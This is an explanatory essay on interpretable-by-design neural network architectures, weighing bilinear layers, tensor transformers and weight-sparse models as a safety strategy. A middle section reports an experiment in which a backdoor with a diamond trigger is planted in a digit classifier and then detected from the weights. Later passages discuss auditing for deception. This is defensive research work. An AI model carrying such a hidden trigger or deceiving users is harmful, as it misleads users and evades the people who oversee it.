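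In the first two layers, about 90% of the interactions (by size) involved the constant input, and multiplying by a constant is a linear operation. Nearly all the multiplication of non-constant inputs happened in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore compute eigenvectors there and trace them back to the image, where they looked like digits. The network was readable largely because it behaved almost like a network with one bilinear layer. We have no reason to expect the same of a model that needs its depth, and Dooms and colleagues warn that interactions across several layers will be harder to interpret.

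The memory needed also grows with the cube of the width. At 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, one layer's full tensor has 69 billion entries, more than eight times the number of weights in the whole model. The small networks were reasonably accurate, but ReLU networks scored between 1.5 and 2.2 points higher at depths of one to four layers.

### Comparing whole networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the table of overlaps to measure how similar two networks are. Their tensor similarity works like cosine similarity but compares the networks' complete polynomials. For single-layer networks, it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, even if the weights look completely different. One version also equals the average agreement between the two networks' outputs on normally distributed random inputs, and researchers can compute it from the weights without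 sampling.

They tested it on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They trained a one-layer network normally on SVHN, then continued training on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as a 9. Its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

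They saved copies of the network before and after this change and checked how clearly several measures separated the two groups. Each measure's score is the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
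| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond trigger gave the clearest signal of the backdoor, but somebody checking for a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. Tensor similarity identified the right digit without using any images.

However, the test compares the altered network with earlier copies known to be clean, which an outside auditor may not have. It also detects any change, harmful or not. In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added ordinary pictures of the digit 9 to the training data, and the similarity for that output shifted sharply too. Someone would still have to work out what the network had learned about 9s. They acknowledge that they demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they identify the components responsible.

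The paper's largest model is a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters. It replaces softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree 5. Across 101 copies saved during training, tensor similarity showed distinct stages, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest copies from the rest. A researcher can use this to see when the model changed, but not what it learned at each stage.

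For stacked layers, the comparison can also miss that two networks compute the same function. One network might square its two inputs and multiply the results, giving *x*₁²·*x*₂², while another multiplies the inputs and squares the result, giving the equivalent (*x*₁*x*₂)². The layer-by-layer calculation that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give for bilinear layers assigns these networks a similarity of 0 because it makes each layer symmetric separately. Making the whole network symmetric would require writing out the full tensor. Two deep networks with a score of 1 still must compute the same function up to scale, but two with a low score might as well.

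### Exact facts are not yet understanding

Logan Riggs, one of the paper's senior authors and an advocate of these architectures, reported in 2026 being unable to interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small. A tensor transformer has bilinear layers and bilinear attention, and GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Riggs found even simple algorithmic tasks difficult. These difficulties are strong counter-evidence, since Riggs knows the tools well and would like them to work. Training isn't the obstacle, because tensor transformers needed only about 4% more data than standard ones in the runs Riggs reports in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*.

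Riggs has since proposed starting with artificial languages that have known rules. In a small example from *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, the weights show that "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. The model also learned four rules that link words further apart, such as "at" after "beach … big". Two of these are easy to see in the attention weights. The other two appear as negative numbers, which the model multiplies by other negative numbers to get a positive effect, so even in a toy language, a person who looks at one matrix at a time can get the sign of a rule wrong.

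A polynomial can be known exactly and still be hard to interpret, because understanding it requires a description that is short enough to follow as well as correct. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats these as separate properties, faithfulness and complexity, and notes that complexity is harder to measure because it depends on who is reading. Polynomial form makes faithful descriptions easy to obtain but does much less to make them short. A bilinear layer as wide as GPT-2 small has 295,296 pairwise coefficients for each output direction, and a model of that size would have 12 such layers.

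In his original argument, Sharkey assumes that people can understand large linear maps, if necessary by concentrating on the largest coefficients. He points out that without this assumption, we couldn't understand even a large linear regression. The assumption is reasonable when a few coefficients dominate, as in the digit classifiers, but much less so when thousands of small ones matter together.

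Another difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that each neuron then contributes to several features, depending on the context, which makes the weights hard to read directly. Multiplication doesn't prevent superposition. Eigenvectors don't necessarily separate the features either, because they must be at right angles to each other and meaningful directions may not be. Pearce and colleagues don't guarantee that an eigenvector stands for a single concept. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports a related problem with quadratic features in language models. The method reliably recovered the same subspace of inputs, but not the same individual directions within it.

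### Why high-degree copies stay opaque

The eigenvector method depends on the degree being 2, so it doesn't generally extend to high-degree copies of standard models, even though these are also polynomials. The eigenvectors of a quadratic's symmetric matrix always split the quadratic into separate squares, which removes the cross terms. The tensors of higher-degree polynomials have no such decomposition in general, so cross terms can remain. The polynomials in Fan and colleagues' copy of Llama have an average degree far above 2.

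A researcher could instead approximate each layer of a standard model with a quadratic, using a method from Belrose and Rigg. They also show that degree 2 is the practical limit for a layer with tens of thousands of inputs, because a degree-*n* approximation needs about *m*·*k*ⁿ coefficients for *k* inputs and *m* neurons. If the best quadratic is a poor fit, they say, their approach alone can do little to interpret the model. The fit was good for a small digit classifier, but that doesn't show it would be good for a layer of a large language model. A bilinear layer avoids this problem because it is already quadratic, so the analysis adds no approximation error.

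Many of the exact facts about a copy would also be irrelevant. Tensor similarity, for example, averages over all inputs, including those outside the approximation range, so behaviour the designer never intended could dominate the result. A copy also keeps the original weights, so someone who couldn't explain Llama before the conversion would still have those weights to explain, plus several hundred polynomial coefficients in every layer.

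## How low-degree language models perform when nothing is encrypted

Without encryption, a designer can keep exact normalisation and full numerical precision, and only has to replace the activation in the feed-forward layers and the softmax in attention. Language models built this way come much closer to the performance of standard models than the encrypted models did. The evidence for this is good for the feed-forward layers but weaker for attention.

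### Feed-forward layers

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared eight feed-forward layers in a transformer trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Three of them apply an activation to one linear map of the input. The other five multiply two linear maps, and four of these first apply an activation to one of the maps. The fifth, the bilinear layer, has no activation. Multiplying two maps takes an extra weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the hidden width of these five layers from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal across all eight.

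| Layer | Multiplies two maps | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | no | 1.683 | 5.38 |
| GELU | no | 1.679 | 5.36 |
| ReLU | no | 1.677 | 5.35 |
| GLU (sigmoid) | yes | 1.663 | 5.28 |
| Bilinear | yes | 1.648 | 5.20 |
| ReGLU (ReLU) | yes | 1.645 | 5.18 |
| SwiGLU (SiLU) | yes | 1.636 | 5.13 |
| GEGLU (GELU) | yes | 1.633 | 5.12 |

The bilinear layer beat all three ordinary activations and came within about 1.5% of the best perplexity. Replacing ReLU with SwiGLU improved log-perplexity by 0.041, and replacing it with the bilinear layer improved it by 0.029, so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication. Shazeer trained each full-length model only once. Across four shorter runs of each, standard deviations ranged from 0.003 to 0.010, so the lead over ReLU is probably real, but the 0.012 gap to SwiGLU is close to the noise. After fine-tuning, the bilinear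 model had the highest exact-match score of the eight models on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and tied with ReLU on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) also found that transformers with SwiGLU and similar gated layers beat the standard transformer. Shazeer offered no serious explanation for why these layers help, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

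SwiGLU is now common in large language models, and it differs from a bilinear layer by one function:

SwiGLU(*x*) = *D*(Swish_β(*Lx*) ⊙ (*Rx*)), where Swish_β(*z*) = *z*·sigmoid(β*z*)

With β = 1, Swish is SiLU. With β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so Swish(*z*) = *z*/2 and the layer is bilinear, apart from a constant factor that the weights can absorb. The difference matters mainly for negative values. At *z* = 3, SiLU gives 2.86 and *z*/2 gives 1.5, but at *z* = −3 they give −0.14 and −1.5. A SwiGLU neuron's output can therefore stay near zero over a wide range of inputs, while a bilinear neuron's output is near zero only when one of its two linear maps gives a value close to zero.

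Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. With the same amount of training data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for the SwiGLU model, which reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336, because the bilinear layer skips the activation and ran faster. They note that a more efficient implementation might change this. Software that merges the activation with neighbouring operations would make the activation add almost no time, so the 6% is probably the safer figure for a large training run.

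A 6% shortfall is easy to make up if more text is available. Dooms and colleagues warn that when data is scarce, repeating it may not close the gap, because additional epochs helped their ReLU networks but sometimes did not help their bilinear ones.

### Converting TinyLlama

Because β connects the two layers continuously, a developer can also convert a trained SwiGLU model into a bilinear one. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, which was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They set β to 0 at the start of one run and lowered it gradually from 1 to 0 in another. Both runs reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens. They then trained a converted model for longer.

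| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 | 12.9 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 | 11.6 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 | 10.5 |
| Original, also fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 | 9.9 |

The fair comparison is with the last row, and the bilinear model's perplexity is about 6% higher than that row's. It is lower than the first row's, but the original model had been trained on different text from the test text. The fine-tuned original had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear model was still improving at 500 million, which is less than a five-thousandth of the original training data.

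In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues repeated the conversion with 400 million tokens, lowering β over the first 120 million, and gave the unconverted model the same continued training. The gap in loss was about 0.05, or 5% in perplexity, and was still shrinking. They tried only one schedule. Both gaps are several times larger than the 0.012 Shazeer found for models trained from scratch, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the short conversion, although the tasks differ.

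Pearce and colleagues caution that conversion may change the model's knowledge and internal circuits unpredictably, so it doesn't provide a way to read the original model. They recommend studying and using the bilinear version itself. The converted model keeps softmax attention, so only its feed-forward layers have low degree.

### Bilinear attention

Replacing softmax is a bigger change. In bilinear attention, every token has two queries and two keys instead of one of each, and the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is the product of two scores:

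weight = (*q*_i·*k*_j)(*q*′_i·*k*′_j)

The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. The query token and the token it attends to each appear twice in this product. The attended token appears a third time in the value that the weight multiplies, so the layer has degree 5.

Logan Riggs tested this design in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* by training four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The models covered every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs compared how many batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0, a perplexity of about 20. Changing the feed-forward layer made almost no difference. Changing the attention slightly increased the number of batches needed, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more than the standard one.

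This is the most direct evidence on whether a low-degree language model can keep up with a standard one, and it is encouraging. But a difference of 4% is small compared with the uncertainties in the experiment:

- The second set of queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters. If computation per batch grows in proportion, 4% more batches means about 14% more computation in total.
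- Riggs assumed that every model took the same time per batch. In practice softmax attention ran much faster, because it had specially optimised code.
- At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse.
- The training code came from modded-nanoGPT, a project whose settings are heavily tuned for softmax attention at about that smaller size. Riggs did not search for settings that suit bilinear attention.

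The last point may explain the poor results for the small models. The gap may also really shrink as models grow, which would be very good news for low-degree networks, but two sizes trained with borrowed settings are not enough to establish that. Fitting a scaling law would require several sizes, each with its own tuned settings.

These experiments can't reliably rank two designs that are 4% apart, because they failed to reproduce a much larger published difference. For a fairer comparison with extra queries and keys, Riggs also tried differential attention, a published method that is supposed to need about 36% less data than ordinary attention. It came out roughly 100% worse. Riggs suggests scale, settings or a coding error as possible causes.

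Riggs's estimate ranges from 15% worse than softmax attention to 10% better, which is a fair reading of the evidence. In *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes* (May 2026), Riggs put the worst case at 15% more training time and added that further constraints to make a model interpretable could reduce efficiency. Riggs does not plan to test larger models soon and considers interpreting the existing ones more urgent.

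Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, including Riggs, see mounting evidence that polynomial models can be competitive with the best standard architectures. They cite two papers for this, one by Pearce and colleagues and one by Shazeer. The models in both papers kept softmax attention.

### Long texts and exact recall

Bilinear attention has a computational advantage on long texts because a product of two dot products equals a single dot product of longer vectors. For example, if *q* = (1, 2), *k* = (3, 1), *q*′ = (2, 1) and *k*′ = (1, 1), the two scores are *q* · *k* = 5 and *q*′ · *k*′ = 3, so the weight is 15. Multiplying every entry of *q* by every entry of *q*′ gives (2, 1, 4, 2), and doing the same with the keys gives (3, 3, 1, 1). The dot product of these longer vectors is also 15.

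The model can therefore combine each long key vector with its token's value and add the results into one running table, which it uses for each new token instead of going back over all the earlier ones. For *n* tokens and a head dimension of *d* (the length of each query and key), the work grows in proportion to *n*·*d*³, compared with *n*²·*d* for softmax. The table takes less computation once *n* exceeds *d*², which is 16,384 tokens for the common value *d* = 128. (Riggs's post gives 1,600, apparently a slip, since the calculation above it comes to 16,000.) For a text of a million tokens, the table would need about 61 times less computation.

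The same algebra limits what the attention can express. The attention weights among *n* tokens form an *n* × *n* table. Before the model masks later tokens, the rank of this table (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most *d*², where *d* is the head dimension, while softmax can reach the full rank of *n*. Looking up any one of *n* earlier tokens without interference from the rest requires rank *n*, so a head of dimension 128 can't do this beyond 16,384 tokens.

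Recall may suffer well before that point, because products separate scores less sharply than exponentials do. Suppose one token among 10,000 is relevant and scores 10, while all the others score 1. Softmax gives the relevant token 45% of the weight. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores, so if both have these values, the weights are 100 and 1, and the relevant token gets about 1% of the total. Training can improve on this by pushing irrelevant scores towards zero, or by giving them opposite signs so that they cancel, but the model has to learn to do this for thousands of tokens at once.

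The tasks most at risk therefore depend on one exact detail, such as copying a long string, finding a name in a contract or reusing a variable defined much earlier in a program. Riggs compared the 500-million-parameter models only on average loss, which is a poor test of these abilities because most words in web text are predictable from their immediate surroundings.

Similar designs provide some relevant evidence. *Repeat after me*, a 2024 paper by Jelassi and colleagues cited in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), found that transformers copy text better than state space models, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. Bilinear attention with a running table also has a fixed-size memory, although a large one. At *d* = 128, each head stores about 2.1 million numbers, as many as a softmax attention head stores for 8,192 tokens.

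*FMMformer* (2021) studied linear attention, which uses one score per pair of tokens instead of a product of two scores. Adding softmax attention over a narrow band of neighbouring tokens improved its results on a copying task and on Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with long inputs. The combination matched or beat a standard transformer on all the Long Range Arena tasks, even though in one of them the band covered only 0.125% of the full attention table. A small amount of softmax may therefore recover much of the lost performance, but the attention is then no longer polynomial.

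Two more recent designs without softmax also did well on long inputs. *MatMuls are Enough for Efficient and Performant Linear-Time Attention*, which builds attention only from matrix multiplications, reports language modelling results similar to a standard transformer's and a Long Range Arena score 5% above the best earlier transformer-based result. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) reports performance comparable to softmax on several small tasks, but its ReLU is not a polynomial. These results show that softmax isn't essential for processing long inputs. They are a weaker test of exact recall, since a classifier can often succeed by combining evidence from the whole text.

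In the available comparisons above a billion parameters, each model changes only part of the transformer. The converted TinyLlama has bilinear feed-forward layers but keeps softmax. The 1.4-billion-parameter PowerSoftmax model, built for encrypted inference, replaces the exponential in softmax but keeps the division. Each performed nearly as well as its standard counterpart, which is a good sign for a model that combines both changes. However, the two small losses in performance could add up or make each other worse.

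### Whether RMSNorm spoils the polynomial

RMSNorm keeps the values in a bilinear network from growing uncontrollably. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm, before its learned scaling factors are applied, as a projection onto a sphere, which changes a vector's length but not its direction.

Although RMSNorm is not a polynomial, Riggs says that it can be treated as part of a tensor network, a computation made only of multiplying and adding arrays of numbers, but doesn't give the argument in the post. For bilinear layers, at least, the algebra is short. Let *r* be the root mean square of the input *x*, so that RMSNorm turns *x* into *x*/*r*. Then

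*D*((*Lx*/*r*) ⊙ (*Rx*/*r*)) = *D*((*Lx*) ⊙ (*Rx*)) / *r*²

Normalising the input only divides the layer's output by one positive number, so the eigenvectors and each one's share of the output stay the same. The earlier two-input example, *y* = *x*₁(*x*₁ + 4*x*₂) + *x*₂·*x*₂, gives 6 for (1, 1) and 600 for (10, 10). With RMSNorm in front, it gives 6 for both.

The square root also disappears, because *r*² is just the average of the squared inputs, which is a polynomial. If *B*(*x*) stands for the bilinear layer without normalisation, adding a skip connection gives

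*x* + *B*(*x*)/*r*² = (*r*²*x* + *B*(*x*)) / *r*²

which is one polynomial divided by another. Further layers of the same kind keep this form, so a whole stack is a ratio of two polynomials. The degree grows faster, however. The numerator can reach degree 3 after one layer and 9 after two, compared with 2 and 4 without normalisation.

This works only if the layer doesn't append a constant to its normalised input. With a constant, some terms contain *r* instead of *r*², so the square root remains. Attention is also more complicated, because each token has its own *r*, which affects how much that token counts relative to the others. In the 500-million-parameter models, Riggs also normalised the queries and keys, and concedes that this step is not a tensor network.

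Any transformer can be written as a tensor in a looser sense. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes TensorLens, which writes the entire model, including normalisation, as a single tensor. But like Golden's linear mappings, it needs a new tensor for every input.

Researchers who want an exact polynomial must give up normalising each token separately. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average size measured over batches, then merged that constant into the weights after training. This is safe for analysis but does not protect against an unusual input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues kept a single normalisation just before the output of their two-layer language model. It divides the values for all tokens by the size of the first token's vector.

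The best evidence on performance and the cleanest weight-based analysis come from different models. Riggs's models have about 500 million parameters and use normalisation throughout, while the language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues could compare exactly from its weights is tiny and has only attention layers. A deep model without RMSNorm would be easier to analyse, but it would lose the normalisation that keeps these networks stable, and Riggs's figure of 4% doesn't include any resulting drop in performance.

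## What the gap means for interpretability by design as a safety strategy

The accuracy gaps that cryptographers measure differ from the accuracy a developer of readable models would lose by using polynomial networks. Encryption makes these networks look worse than they need to be in some ways, but the usual methods of building encrypted networks make them look better in others.

### Which findings carry over

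A readable model can use division, which encryption rules out. This matters most in transformers. In Fan and colleagues' copy of Llama-3-8B, most of the polynomial degree went into inverse square roots, which unencrypted software can calculate directly. The limit on depth under encryption also led Baruch and colleagues to remove skip connections, which probably help polynomial networks stay accurate. Limited precision kept Diaa and colleagues from using their most accurate polynomial, but a readable model might not be able to use it either, since the clearest methods for analysing weights need degree 2.

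High-degree copies create the opposite bias, because they can match a standard model closely without being any more readable.

Starting from a trained standard model also makes the gap between polynomial and standard networks look small. Baruch and colleagues' classifiers inherited their weights from a trained standard network, so their accuracy shows that a polynomial network can keep a good solution, but not that it could have found one by itself. The developer also has to train the standard model first. Testing only small models can hide a gap altogether. Among Xie and colleagues' quadratic VanillaNets, only the stronger ones lost much accuracy.

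Nobody can calculate how far these biases cancel, so a two-point loss on CIFAR-100 can't be used to estimate how much performance a language model would lose. The findings about training carry over better, since keeping values in range helps with or without encryption. The most relevant estimate of the performance loss is Riggs's 4% for unencrypted models with 500 million parameters.

### The safety argument

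The case for readable architectures as a safety strategy rests on four claims:

1. A readable architecture costs little more than a standard one.
2. People can understand a capable model built this way.
3. Their understanding reveals dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss.
4. Developers adopt the architecture where the danger is.

The evidence on cost is encouraging but thin, since it comes mostly from one size of model with settings tuned for softmax attention.

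The claim about understanding is the weakest. Researchers can interpret small image classifiers, but Riggs can't yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small. In *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes*, Riggs attributes this more to missing concepts than to missing tools. Tensor networks let researchers define any calculation on the weights, but nobody knows how to define a feature, a circuit or simplicity. Riggs still gives this line of research a 40% chance of solving the whole problem.

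Understanding how a network works might also fail to reveal that it is dangerous. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues needed clean earlier copies of a network to detect its backdoor. An auditor looking for deception may have neither a clean copy nor an agreed description of what deception looks like in the weights.

Riggs writes in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* that developers would be very unlikely to use tensor networks as frontier models if they scaled much worse, say by 50%.

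The strategy needs all four claims to be true. Suppose Riggs's 40% estimate for understanding is right and each other claim has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The strategy then has a 29% chance of success. Proving that the architecture is cheap would raise this only to 32%, while solving interpretation would raise it to 73%. This supports Riggs's decision to work on interpretation before training larger models.

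### What 4%, 15% or 50% would cost

A developer planning to spend $100 million on computation for one training run could pay extra to match a standard model's performance, or keep to its budget and accept a slightly weaker model.

To estimate how much weaker, we need to know how loss depends on compute. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained standard language models of many sizes and found that the best achievable loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.060, where *C* is the training compute. The last column of the table gives the time until the developer has enough compute for the more compute-intensive design, if its compute doubles every year.

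| Compute needed, relative to standard | Extra cost | Increase in loss on the same budget | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | $4 million | 0.2% | 3 weeks |
| 1.15 times | $15 million | 0.8% | 10 weeks |
| 1.5 times | $50 million | 2.5% | 7 months |
| 10 times | $900 million | 15% | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | $9.9 billion | 32% | 6.6 years |

A developer that cared about safety could easily absorb 4%, and 15% would still be a small sacrifice for a model that people really understood. At 50%, a competitor with the same budget would be seven months ahead. A design that takes more computation per word also makes every query more expensive to run after training.

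These figures assume that the percentage stays the same at every scale. Suppose instead that the standard model's loss falls as *A*·*C*^−*a* and the readable model's as *B*·*C*^−*b*. To match a standard model trained with compute *C*, the readable one needs

*C*′ = (*B*/*A*)^(1/*b*) · *C*^(*a*/*b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, *C*′ is a fixed multiple of *C*. If *b* is even slightly smaller than *a*, the multiple grows with *C*. With *a* = 0.060 and *b* = 0.058, the multiple grows by about 8% for every tenfold increase in compute. A 4% penalty in a small experiment would become 55% in a run with 100,000 times as much compute.

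A difference of 0.002 between the exponents is no larger than the uncertainty Madsen and colleagues report for their standard models, so even a careful scaling study might miss it. Riggs has not fitted exponents for tensor transformers. A first attempt at this needn't be expensive, since Riggs spent only about $500 on computing for all the experiments in that post.

### Weight-sparse transformers

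OpenAI has tried a different way of making language models readable, by forcing most of their weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections for a person to trace.

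They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every neuron outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. At the same training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

The circuit for closing a string has just nine connections. An early layer detects quotation marks and records whether each is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

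Another circuit decides whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit therefore revealed an unknown fault, but the fault is harmless and each circuit took a researcher about a day to understand.

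Explaining a circuit of two neurons and two attention channels is far from explaining dangerous behaviour. In a comment on leogao's 2025 post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to the circuitry for a model's goals and principles, which is presumably much larger. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

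Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a language model to write a short rule for when each sampled weight matters. They tested each rule by deleting the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, which should barely affect the model's performance if the rule is right. Rules held up reliably on new text for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

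The circuits might not be faithful either. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's real computations. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs instead of averages. Bilinear layers, by contrast, have exact descriptions, but these may be too long to follow.

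The biggest difference between the two designs is how much compute they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and use. Better software could reduce this, but much of the difference comes from the hardware. Graphics chips have special circuits for multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, these perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose circuits that can skip scattered zeros perform about 60 trillion. Training also still involves calculations on full matrices, which are needed to determine which zero weights should become nonzero.

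Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities. The hardware argument against them doesn't apply to bilinear layers, which use the same full matrix multiplications as SwiGLU.

### Other readable language models

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, made the activations sparse instead of the weights. Before each feed-forward layer, their ParityTransformer expresses its activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large fixed set. The layer receives only this sparse code, so any feature it uses must appear there. Storing so many directions would take too much memory, so the software computes each one from its index when needed.

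Mack and colleagues estimate that this design takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as a standard transformer. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 6.7 times as many tokens and 1.22 times as long per token, or about 8 times as long overall. The same calculation gives about 14 for their model with 205 million parameters. The lower ratio for the larger model is encouraging, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

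The real multiple may also be higher. The larger standard model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, or 2.3 per parameter. The usual rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a smaller standard model trained for longer might have reached the same loss with less compute.

The ParityTransformer gave mixed results for eight times the resources. Researchers could change its answers with fewer edits than they needed with sparse autoencoders on a standard model. But it scored 0.796 on an automated test of how well short descriptions fit the features, while two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.859 and 0.891.

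Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built the largest of these models, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and produces text by filling in masked words. Just before the output, a concept module splits the model's final vector into three parts: a combination of labelled concepts from a library of about 33,000, a combination of unlabelled concepts, and a remainder. Each possible word's score is the sum of the contributions from these parts, so a user can see exactly how much a labelled concept raised or lowered it.

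The forum post *Steerling-8B* is only partly right to object that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, because the model adds them up to produce it. But the layers that choose the concepts are an ordinary transformer, and the module doesn't explain their choices. A decision to deceive a user could take place entirely in those layers.

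Madsen and colleagues also report that predictions depend more on the concept module as training compute grows. But their measure counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that people can understand more of the model.

On cost, they conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. This is plausible because the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B. But their scaling curves can't settle the question. The curve fitted to small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, an error of 0.11. Based on their exponent for standard models of this type, needing 50% more compute would raise the loss by only about 0.06, so the error is large enough to hide such a penalty.

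*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) changes attention instead. It passes information between words through a set of learned vectors, some of which came to represent nameable concepts such as "woman". As with Steerling-8B, only some parts of the model have labels, which is much less than the complete description that bilinear layers offer in principle.

### Where readable models could be used

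The most ambitious plan is to replace the architecture of frontier models, because the most capable systems are also the ones whose hidden behaviour could do the most harm. If the 4% gap holds at scale, it is too small to support the objection that no developer will accept a handicap in a competitive market. A stronger objection is that developers would get no benefit in return yet, because nobody can interpret the resulting model. Advocates can reply that the new architecture at least makes future methods applicable, whereas a model with standard layers may never allow the same exact analysis. That possibility is a reason to run larger tests now, but hardly a reason for a developer to switch.

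Riggs would start with narrow models for high-stakes work such as medicine, banking and electricity grids, and keep black-box models for tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. Narrow models are small enough (10 to 150 million parameters for medical imaging, by Riggs's estimate) that even a tenfold increase in training cost could be affordable. Riggs expects that models at this price would support a multi-billion-dollar industry if people could fully understand them.

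Regulators could then require them. Riggs compares this to mammography in the United States, where radiologists introduced voluntary accreditation in 1987. Only half the providers applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. A disaster can speed up regulation if a remedy already exists. After seven people died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, regulators required tamper-evident packaging within two months.

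Both precedents depended on a working remedy, and readable models don't yet provide one. The tensor transformer that Riggs can't yet interpret is no larger than some medical imaging networks. An imaging network may be easier to interpret because it does only one job. But hospitals already buy radiology products whose only explanations are heat maps made after training, so demand for something better is uncertain.

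This plan also leaves general-purpose models opaque, and they are the main concern for people who worry about deception or loss of control. Riggs answers that profitable, reliable narrow models could draw investment away from unreliable general ones. Only a very large shift in investment would reduce those risks much.

Other researchers prefer to analyse the standard models that people already use, which requires no change of architecture. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary language model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If so, standard models may be less tangled than advocates of new architectures assume.

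It is hard to know whether an explanation of a model is true. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders, a popular tool, on a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, so it produced the right outputs through the wrong mechanism. Mack and colleagues also cite work in which autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights scored almost as well on automated interpretability tests as those fitted to trained transformers. Defenders of these methods can point out that the faithfulness of weight-sparse circuits is also in doubt, so a special architecture doesn't automatically solve the problem.

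Readable models could be useful for safety research even if nobody deploys them. A bilinear layer has an exact description, so researchers can check general-purpose interpretability tools against it. They can also use such layers to study how networks learn. When Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer on modular addition, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, but tensor similarity showed that the function kept changing until near the end of training.

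OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise presents sparse models as a complement to analyzing ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, and to look for the same kinds of circuits in frontier models.

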